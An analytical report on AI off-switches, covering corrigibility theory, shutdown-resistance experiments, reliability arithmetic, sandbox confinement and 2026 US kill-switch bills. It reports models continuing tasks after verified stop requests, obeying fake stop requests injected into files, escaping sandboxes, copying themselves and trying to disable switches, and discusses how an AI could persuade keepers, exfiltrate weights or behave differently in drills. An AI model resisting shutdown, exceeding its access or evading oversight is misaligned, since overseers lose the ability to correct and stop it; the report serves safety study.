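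Thorstad objects that an agent trained to be neutral about the length of a game would give up large rewards. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100. An ordinary agent would extend the game and collect 100. A neutral agent would pick between the two at random and collect about 50 on average, however much the reward for the long game grew. People often want an AI to take longer when doing so gives a better result. Cullen and colleagues recognise the problem, and their measure of usefulness counts only how well an agent does for the length of game it gets.

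Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps the agent's preferences complete but gives them a strict order. Deferring to people comes first, followed by keeping the switch available, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no amount of success at the task can make up for a failure to defer. Nayebi proves that such an agent always waits for the human, even a fallible one, in a single round of the game with private information. He extends the result to longer tasks and to agents that create other agents, and puts a limit on how often an imperfectly trained system would fail.

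Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent, even though it waits for the human, can still do harm on average. To rule this out, he has to assume that the human stops the agent whenever stopping is the better choice, and a keeper whom the AI had persuaded to let it continue wouldn't do that. His truthfulness score depends only on whether each statement is true, so an AI could get full marks while describing the benefits of its plan and leaving out the risks. Developers would also have to train the five values into a real system, and Nayebi accepts that the difficulty then moves to collecting suitable data and testing the result.

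### Telling a model to stop

Experiments can test whether present models behave as these theories predict. Thorstad regards a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues as the most comprehensive he had found. They gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would trigger a script to shut the model down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, still answered later problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

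Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced this rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Adding that they should comply even if shutdown interrupted the task left Grok 4 at 67 per cent. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the prompt said that the shutdown instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* studied Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same set-up to find the cause of the resistance. The model was trying to finish what it took to be its main job. The resistance vanished when the researchers made it clear that shutdown came first. According to Thorstad, they also removed it in three leading models by explaining that, to allow the shutdown, the models only had to keep asking for the next problem. The resistance disappeared even when the researchers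 told the models that a more capable system would replace them.

That last result fits the argument about fetching coffee quite well, since the models had a task and a shutdown would have interrupted it. It is hard to explain if the models were trying to survive. The clearer instructions worked by changing the task. Developers can do this easily as long as a model takes its goals from its instructions, but rewording the prompt might not be enough if training had given the model a lasting goal of its own.

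Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (October 2026) tested newer models much more broadly in *ShutdownMod*. They took 150 recorded sessions of software work, including 50 real conversations between developers and an AI. They cut each recording at ten different points, inserted one of six requests to stop, and asked each of seven models to continue, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether a request came from their real operator.

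The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests based on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent of those based on command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent of those based on the developers' conversations. The rates differed greatly between models. The signature check helped in the command-line tests.

| Model | Didn't stop, signature check available | Didn't stop, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
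|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

For the last column, the researchers hid a fake request to stop in a file or search result that the agent read while working. The agent had no way to check the request, and the right response was to carry on. Gemini usually obeyed real requests but also obeyed most of the fake ones. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the fakes, but also many real requests that it couldn't verify. An AI that stops for anybody is easy to sabotage, so an off-switch needs a way to prove who is pressing it.

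In the developers' conversations, 60.8 per cent of the failures came after verification had confirmed that the request was real. When models gave a reason, they often put the task first or wrote that they had nearly finished. When Kimi was warned that it had almost used up its budget, it treated this as a reason to hurry and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

In most of the failures on the programming and command-line tasks, the model issued its next command without refusing or asking for a delay, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed them. Some of the failures in the developers' conversations were hardly resistance. In 18.5 per cent of those that the researchers classified by reason, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

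These tests measure whether a model stops when somebody asks. The operators could still have ended the program themselves, and the results don't show that a model would have resisted. A good score also doesn't mean that a model is safe to leave unsupervised. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always stopped on request, but it was also one of the two models involved in the break-in at Hugging Face, where nobody asked it to stop for several days.

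### Thorstad's case that the danger is unproven

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations. But he argues that nobody has yet supported the much stronger claim behind many warnings about AI: that it would be hard to build a competent agent that stops on request even when continuing would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects).

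Thorstad begins with the instrumental argument. An AI may have many goals, some of which may concern people's welfare or wishes, and running for longer might serve one goal but damage the rest. A catastrophe would ruin most of what an AI with any concern for people could want. Anyone who predicts that an AI would resist shutdown in that situation has to assume that it cares little about people or cares much more about something else, and Thorstad thinks this assumption needs its own argument.

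Thorstad makes a similar point about Thornley's first theorem, using his dog as an example. The dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but once Thorstad tells him to drop it, he would rather drop it. Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. An urgent request to stop is new information, suggesting that something terrible may happen if the agent continues. An AI that cares about the outcome should then want to stop, much as the robot in the off-switch game does. Thorstad grants that an AI may not always do what people want, but he thinks this falls far short of showing that it would ignore an emphatic warning and destroy humanity.

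Neth's objection applies here because a sufficiently confident AI may decide that the person asking it to stop is mistaken. A keeper's warning, "stop, this will kill everyone", is strong evidence only if the AI doesn't already have an explanation for why a frightened person would say that. Thorstad notes Neth's criticism but doesn't answer it in detail.

Whether an AI would leave its off-switch alone also depends largely on why it is about to cause a catastrophe. If it cares about people and has made a mistake, a warning may well stop it. If training has left it with goals in which people hardly matter, it will mainly learn from the warning that somebody is about to press the button. Keepers need the switch most in the second case, and the good behaviour of ordinary systems is poor evidence of how such an AI would act. Thorstad could fairly reply that this describes the dangerous case without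 showing that it is likely. The disagreement is then about how often training produces such goals, which theorems about shutdown can't settle.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar considered a trained agent in a situation unlike any it had met before. They assumed that it was equally likely to have learned any of the goals that fitted its training. If there is one way to shut down and many ways to carry on, most of those goals favour carrying on. Thorstad rejects the assumption because modern systems carry lessons over to new cases. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it has never seen one.

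Thornley reasonably argues that even if developers reward an agent for not blocking the shutdown button, a powerful agent could still hide its behaviour, mislead its keepers, make threats, build a decoy button or get another system to interfere. Nobody can yet tell whether the agent has learned a general aversion to all of these or only to the tricks that came up in training. The aversion might also be too weak to survive a much greater opportunity than any in training. "Don't steal snakes" is a simpler lesson than "don't interfere with your keepers' control", and even people find it hard to draw the boundary between informing keepers and manipulating them. Thorstad thinks developers would need to train this specific aversion only if the agent were already disposed to cause a catastrophe and resist requests to stop, but a safeguard is meant for when the rest of the training has gone wrong.

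Thorstad points out that the experiments by Schlatter and colleagues used a single task in which nobody could come to harm, that most of the stubborn resistance came from one model, and that clearer instructions removed it. ShutdownMod weakens his objections about the single task and the single model, since it covers many tasks and finds some non-compliance in every model, occasionally after a verified request. His main objection still applies, because none of ShutdownMod's tasks would have led to a catastrophe. A model that finishes a software repair after an order to stop might still stop at once if it learned that lives were at risk.

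Researchers can't run the decisive experiment, but they could get closer by training a small model to strongly pursue some harmless outcome, then asking it to stop when stopping would sacrifice that outcome. They could compare its responses with and without an explanation of the harm in continuing. If a good explanation reliably outweighed the trained goal, that would support Thorstad. If stronger goals led to more resistance whatever the researchers said, Thornley's worry would look more serious. The test would also have to look real to the model. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges recognised tests built from real developers' conversations as tests much less often than those built from standard benchmarks, so recordings of real work would be a good place to start.

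## What a reliable off-switch is worth

How much an off-switch protects people depends on more than the switch itself. Somebody has to notice the danger in time, a person with the power to act has to decide to press, and pressing has to stop every running copy. The switch prevents the harm only if all of this happens, so its reliability is

R = N × D × S

where N is the chance that somebody notices in time, D is the chance that a keeper who knows of the danger decides to press, and S is the chance that pressing stops every copy.

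With invented values of 0.8 for N, 0.7 for D and 0.9 for S, R is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504. If a successful stop prevents the whole loss and a failed one prevents none of it, the switch averts about half the expected loss, even though each step looks fairly dependable. If the AI is good at persuading its keepers and D falls to 0.2, R drops to 0.144 and the switch averts only about a seventh of the expected loss.

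Improving the switch would hardly help in that case. A perfect switch, with S at 1, would raise R only from 0.144 to 0.16, while restoring the keepers' judgement would bring it back to 0.504. At OpenAI in September 2026, the weak step was the last one, since staff responded quickly but took two and a half hours to stop the run. A company therefore has to find its weakest step before it spends money on the switch.

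Each probability in the formula assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable AI could lower all three probabilities at once. If it cut each to 0.2, R would be 0.008.

### The cost of false alarms

Keepers will sometimes stop a harmless system, which reduces the value of an off-switch. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a dangerous episode that would cost $100 billion, so the expected loss is $1 billion a year. A switch with a reliability of 0.504 saves $504 million of that on average. If the keepers also stop a harmless system ten times a year, at $20 million a time, false alarms cost $200 million and the switch is worth $304 million a year.

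With D at 0.2, the switch saves only $144 million. If there are still ten false alarms, the switch costs $56 million a year more than it saves. But keepers who have become reluctant to press it may also stop fewer harmless systems. If false alarms fell in the same proportion as D, they would cost about $57 million, and the switch would still be worth having. The worst case is an AI that talks its keepers out of pressing the switch only when the AI is dangerous, because the company then pays for all the false alarms and gets little protection.

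The same figures show how sure a keeper needs to be. Pressing is worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real, q, satisfies

q > C / (S × L)

where C is the cost of stopping the system and L is the loss if nobody stops it. With C at $20 million, S at 0.9 and L at $100 billion, q only has to exceed about one in 4,500. A keeper who waits for strong evidence before ordering a cheap pause is therefore waiting too long.

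More sensitive monitoring raises N but also produces more false alarms. In the original example, raising N from 0.8 to 0.95 would save another $94.5 million a year. If that also tripled the false alarms from ten to 30, the 20 extra pauses would cost $400 million at $20 million each, and the change would be a mistake. At $2 million each, they would cost $40 million, and the change would be worth making. Making pauses cheaper can therefore improve safety as much as improving the monitor, because it lets the company act on weaker warnings.

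### What follows if confinement fails

An AI that can get out of its sandbox can't necessarily get round its off-switch, though people often assume it can. Anthropic's sandboxes failed because somebody had left a connection open, which is weak evidence about whether a stop command works. The company still stopped all its hacking tests on the day it began its review.

An escape is evidence against the off-switch if the AI got out through skill. Suppose the switch has a reliability of 0.504 after an ordinary mistake but only 0.05 against an AI skilled enough to break out. If keepers who learn of an escape think the two explanations equally likely, they should expect a reliability of about 0.28. They should also find out which explanation is right, since the switch is about ten times as reliable if the cause was a mistake.

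Weaker confinement makes a switch more valuable as a backup if the switch stays as reliable as before. When the chance of an escape rises from 5 to 20 per cent, people need the switch four times as often, so it prevents four times as much harm. But confinement may be getting weaker because the AI is getting more capable, which can also make the switch less reliable. If R falls from 0.504 to 0.1 over the same period, the chance that the switch prevents a disaster falls from 2.5 per cent (0.05 × 0.504) to 2 per cent (0.2 × 0.1), even though people need it four times as often.

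Confinement and an off-switch can restrain a less capable AI whatever its motives, because it lacks the skill to get past them. If a system can outwit everyone who guards it, they may help only if its motives are good, which is why Bostrom treated limits on capability as a supplement. But motives need not be wholly good or bad. Developers are more likely to produce a system that behaves well in most situations and badly in a few, and a switch is useful in those few. A switch is also useful for an AI with entirely good motives, since it could make a mistake that somebody else notices first.

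### How confinement helps the switch

Confinement that eventually fails can still make a switch more reliable. While an AI runs only on machines its keepers know about, they can stop every copy by stopping those machines. Once it has a copy elsewhere, S may fall close to zero, however well the original button works.

Confinement also gives keepers more time to stop a system. Suppose a model finds a way to send out its own weights, which take up 100 gigabytes. At 100 megabytes a second, the transfer would take about 17 minutes. If the sandbox limits all outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, it would take nearly 28 hours. Keepers who needed two and a half hours to stop the system would be far too late at the faster speed but would have plenty of time at the slower one. The limit raises the chance that somebody stops the transfer before a complete copy gets out, although it doesn't close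 the leak.

A switch helps confinement in return, because keepers can use it at the first sign that a system is testing its limits. But trusting either too much weakens both, because staff may ignore an alarm if they think the sandbox is secure, or give the system more access if they think they can always switch it off.

The two safeguards are much weaker together if the same person controls them. Suppose that confinement fails one time in ten and that the switch, quite independently, fails about half the time. Both then fail about 5 per cent of the time. Now give one keeper the power both to widen the AI's access and to dismiss alarms, and suppose the AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning that keeper over. The chance that both safeguards fail becomes

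0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335

which is nearly seven times as high. The keeper doesn't have to want a disaster. An engineer who believes that an agent needs one more network connection to finish a job, and that the alarm about it is a nuisance, could defeat both safeguards in a morning. Companies can reduce this risk by giving the two powers to different people and by having several keepers, any of whom can order a stop.

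### An AI whose first goal is to be shut down

Most proposals for an off-switch have people decide when to use it. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, points out that people must then judge well whether a system has become too dangerous and act on that judgement, even though they may be tempted to keep enjoying its benefits. He explores a design that gives the AI itself the goal of being shut down.

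Being shut down would be the AI's main goal, and doing useful work would come second. A system of modest ability would work because it couldn't reach its off-switch, but one that became dangerously capable would reach the switch and turn itself off. Conitzer compares this to a safety valve that opens when the pressure in a boiler reaches a set level. In another version, the operators promise to shut the AI down if it does its work reasonably well.

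The AI might shut itself down in a dangerous way, such as by blowing up the world or by first building other AI systems to make sure it stayed off. Conitzer therefore puts it inside two nested sandboxes. The outer one is as strong as the developers can make it. The inner one is deliberately weaker, with a simple, fast and reliable off button just outside. The developers design the inner sandbox so that if the AI has any ability that would worry them, it can use that ability to get out quickly.

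For example, they might worry that the AI will gain unrestricted access to the web, directly or by getting a person to help. They could set up a public web page, tell the AI about it, and arrange for a single visit to shut the AI down. An AI that gained access would then visit the page, since that would achieve its main goal at once. To guard against manipulation, they could include puzzles about what other people believe and intend. These would have to be easier than manipulating the keepers, so that the AI would solve them first.

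Conitzer credits earlier work with the basic idea, especially *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2025) by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson. By his account, they too discuss designing a setup in which dangerous abilities give an AI access to a shutdown button, and offering it access in exchange for completing tasks. Conitzer works out a layout for this and asks what would have to be true for anyone to prove it safe.

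His answer is a short argument with strong assumptions. To simplify it, imagine a single scale of ability from 0 to 100, on which a system becomes dangerous at 80 and can leave the inner sandbox at 60. The developers will never build a dangerous system if:

1. every dangerous ability has a lower level that is enough to reach the button, here 60;
2. the developers test a system somewhere between 60 and 80 before they try anything stronger;
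3. that system presses the button immediately;
4. the developers then stop building stronger systems.

A jump from 55 to 85 from one model to the next would break the second assumption, and the developers would get no warning. The first is hard to satisfy because real systems have many abilities, and the developers would have to think of every dangerous one in advance. The third depends on training, because developers can't write a goal directly into a modern model. A model that has also learned to complete every task might delay its shutdown to finish its work, perhaps making major changes to the world along the way.

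Conitzer also worries about how the owners would respond when the AI switches itself off. They would lose a valuable product, and they might restart it with a stronger inner sandbox. On the same scale, they might move the way out from 60 to 75, and after the next shutdown to 90. The AI would then become dangerous before it could reach the button. Competition between companies would make this more tempting. Conitzer thinks a restart could be reasonable if the developers had first studied what happened and learned something that justified it. But restarting straight away with a harder exit would defeat the purpose of the design.

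The AI takes over two links in the chain, noticing the danger and deciding to press the switch, so it has no reason to talk a keeper out of either. Somebody still has to decide to leave it off, and the AI's work might influence that decision. Conitzer considers keeping a system completely sealed and reading its results only after shutting it down, and notes that the system could have written those results to trick people into turning it back on.

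Conitzer also worries that an AI might expect similar systems elsewhere to make the same choices it does. It could then delay its own shutdown to help them shut down first, because helping them would be evidence that they would help it. He suggests defining the goal as shutdown without help from other AI systems, which might be enough to prevent this. He admits that such worries may seem fanciful for present systems, but developers are likely to misjudge how a much more sophisticated system thinks.

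The design would be most useful alongside other safeguards. Even if the developers overlooked one dangerous ability, another might emerge first and trigger the shutdown. But nobody has shown that a large model would reliably learn such a goal, so the design is still a research proposal.

### Stopping a system in many data centres

Conitzer's button has to stop the AI completely, or the AI may go on acting to make sure the button worked. That is difficult for a widely used model. According to experts whose doubts Stan relays from Bloomberg, large models run in data centres around the world designed to have no single point of failure, and a company may not control all of them. If one site loses power, others take over its work, so cutting off one building does not stop the model.

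A company can use software to stop the copies it controls by refusing new requests, ending running tasks and withdrawing its agents' credentials. One command may reach every site, but it has to work at all of them. If each site independently has a 0.9 chance of stopping, the chance that all ten sites stop is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, and for 50 sites it is about half of 1 per cent. Real sites are not independent, because many of them rely on the same command and the same staff. A good system could therefore stop them all, though a single fault could also leave them all running. A company can improve its chances by repeating the command and checking each site separately.

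A developer needs other people's help to stop copies on customers' machines, and it may not know about stolen ones. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models have already tried to copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives and disable an off-switch. These attempts may not have succeeded, but they are a reason for engineers to design the switch for a system that may work against it.

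Vermeer, the RAND scientist who doubted that anybody could unplug an AI worldwide, has also studied what governments could do about one that had already spread that far. He looked at using specialised AI programs to fight the rogue one, shutting down the global internet, and detonating nuclear weapons high above the Earth to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. None of these was dependable. A defensive AI might itself get out of control. Shutting down the internet would stop copies of the rogue AI from communicating, but each could keep running wherever it had power, and hospitals and banks would lose services they need. A nuclear pulse would destroy equipment that people depend on and might miss some of the machines running the AI.

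Governments would also find it very hard to decide whether to use such measures. If a last resort cost $50 billion and had the same 0.9 chance of preventing a $100 billion loss, they would need to be more than 55 per cent sure that the danger was real. For the $20 million pause, the required probability was about one in 4,500. A larger threatened loss would lower the required probability, but officials would still have to act on disputed evidence and accept harm that was certain. Stopping an AI costs least before it has spread, when the evidence against it is also likely to be weakest.

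### Kill-switch bills and orders in the United States

American lawmakers disagree about who should hold the switch. None of their main proposals from 2026 had created a binding requirement by late November.

| Proposal | Who could order a stop | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | In a House committee in late November |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company that makes the model | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September |
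| California's executive order | State officials, under later recommendations | Recommendations published in November |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most detailed proposal. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would apply to companies that offer others an AI system whose development took more than $100 million of computing power and which earned them at least $500 million in the previous year. The bill's text would also require these companies to be able to suspend particular accounts without stopping the whole system. After an emergency order, a company would have to confirm that it had complied, and the government would check by audit or inspection. Requiring confirmation and checking it is valuable because people at OpenAI were confused in September about whether their training run had stopped.

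The Secretary could give an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. They also include interference with a shutdown order, hiding from a monitor, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, so the Secretary would not have to wait for deaths or huge losses. But companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, and agents needed less than 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems. Unless companies reported much sooner than the law required, an order might come too late to prevent harm.

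The bill may not cover the break-in that prompted it. Incidents count only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a test. Broadband Breakfast adds that one of the models was unreleased, whereas the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. The bill defines red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws) as taking place in a controlled environment, so the exemption arguably ended once the agents left their sandbox. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that the exemption still applied. The Secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, which could bring in unreleased models. Congress would do better to close the testing gap in the bill itself, because most of the failures disclosed in 2026 happened in tests.

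Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company with sales of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so it might prefer the larger fine to switching off its main product. The Attorney General could also take the company to court, which may be a stronger threat.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in every advanced model sold in the United States but let the company decide whether to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul objected, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul said Congress should understand the technology better first, and asked whether doctors would have to "build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis".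 He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligence, but Kennedy refused because he thought another study could delay action further. Paul's worry about scope is reasonable if the requirement is vague, but a threshold based on development costs, like the one in the House bill, would exclude most small medical programs.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that revived a kill-switch idea he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order asked experts to consider a switch alongside independent audits but did not yet require one, according to CBS News (2026, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). Newsom named four advisers the following week. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California,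 2026) describes a further proposal to place independent reviewers inside AI companies to check safety claims. Such reviewers could make it more likely that someone notices a danger, which a switch alone does not do.

The recommendations that Newsom released in November would let state officials order an immediate emergency shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Federal law could limit California's next steps. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would keep state laws more protective than the federal ones, but no revised text had followed by the end of the month.

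### Misuse of the switch

Whoever controls an off-switch could also use it on a harmless AI. In *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, a commentary for the conservative site Townhall, Charles (2026) objects that the House bill would let the government shut AI technology down "on a whim". But the bill requires the Secretary to determine that an incident has occurred, consult other officials, keep the response proportionate and report to Congress, and it lets the company ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

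These restraints would mostly take effect after the system was off. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The idea of a goal that nobody intended is also broad enough to cover many ordinary software faults. An official who wanted to punish a company could probably find an incident to cite, and a court might take weeks to rule against the official.

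Requiring a court to review every shutdown order before it took effect would protect against wrongful orders, but it would also leave a dangerous system running for weeks. A better compromise would be to let one official order a short pause, say three days, that ends unless an independent panel extends it. This would limit the damage from a wrongful order. The panel would have to meet quickly, though, because an AI could escape a longer shutdown just by delaying the panel's decision until the pause ended.

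Giving companies the switch, as Kennedy proposes, avoids government misuse but leaves the decision to people who would lose money by pressing it. Criminals or a hostile state might also try to steal the switch, since one false command could stop a service that millions use. Requiring proof of who sent the command would help, as long as the checks did not block the real keepers in an emergency.

### Dependence on AI services

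The more people rely on an AI, the more it costs to switch off. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the question of how businesses would keep operating if the government ordered their model off. If stopping a system cost $5 billion because so many hospitals and banks used it, the keeper in the earlier example would need to be about 5.6 per cent sure of the danger before switching it off, instead of 0.02 per cent. The same warning of the same danger might justify a pause in the system's first month but not five years later.

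Conitzer describes a version of this problem for his own design. A powerful AI might work for years without reaching the button, while people came to depend on it, perhaps for survival, and then one day reach it and switch itself off. He suggests using puzzles that a system either solves immediately or never solves, so that any shutdown comes early. Going back to an older model might not help, because the discovery that let the newer one reach the button could work for the older one too.

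The House bill would have the Secretary consider whether stopping a system could disrupt critical infrastructure, and consider requiring companies to be able to move essential work to a backup or an earlier version. This is sensible because a backup makes a shutdown less disruptive, so keepers are more willing to use the off-switch. But the backup should not share the original system's fault. After the July break-in, OpenAI had to shut down a whole family of related models, and a hospital that relied on that family for both its main system and its backup would have lost both. Customers could also practise working without the system for a few hours, to learn what a shutdown would disrupt before an emergency requires one.

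### False confidence

Conitzer warns that his safety valve should not persuade people that they can "safely charge ahead" with more advanced AI. The same danger applies to any switch. Suppose a company installs one with a reliability of 0.504, which leaves 0.496 of the expected loss. If the switch makes its managers feel safe enough to run systems that are twice as likely to become dangerous, the expected loss is

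2 × 0.496 = 0.992

of what it was before, and the company has gained almost nothing. If persuasion has cut the reliability to 0.144, the expected loss rises by 71 per cent, so the public would have been safer with no switch and more cautious managers.

Regular tests can correct some of this confidence. Stan reports that California's order tells officials to check repeatedly that a kill switch works. An unannounced drill could measure how long a company takes to stop every copy it knows about, and whether the staff on duty are willing to use the switch when doing so costs money. Drills are less useful for estimating how often a company would notice a real danger, because the organisers decide what the warning looks like. An AI that recognised a drill might also let the switch work, then resist it in a real emergency. A company should therefore treat good results as an upper limit on the switch's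 reliability, and should not give the system more access just because the last drill went well.
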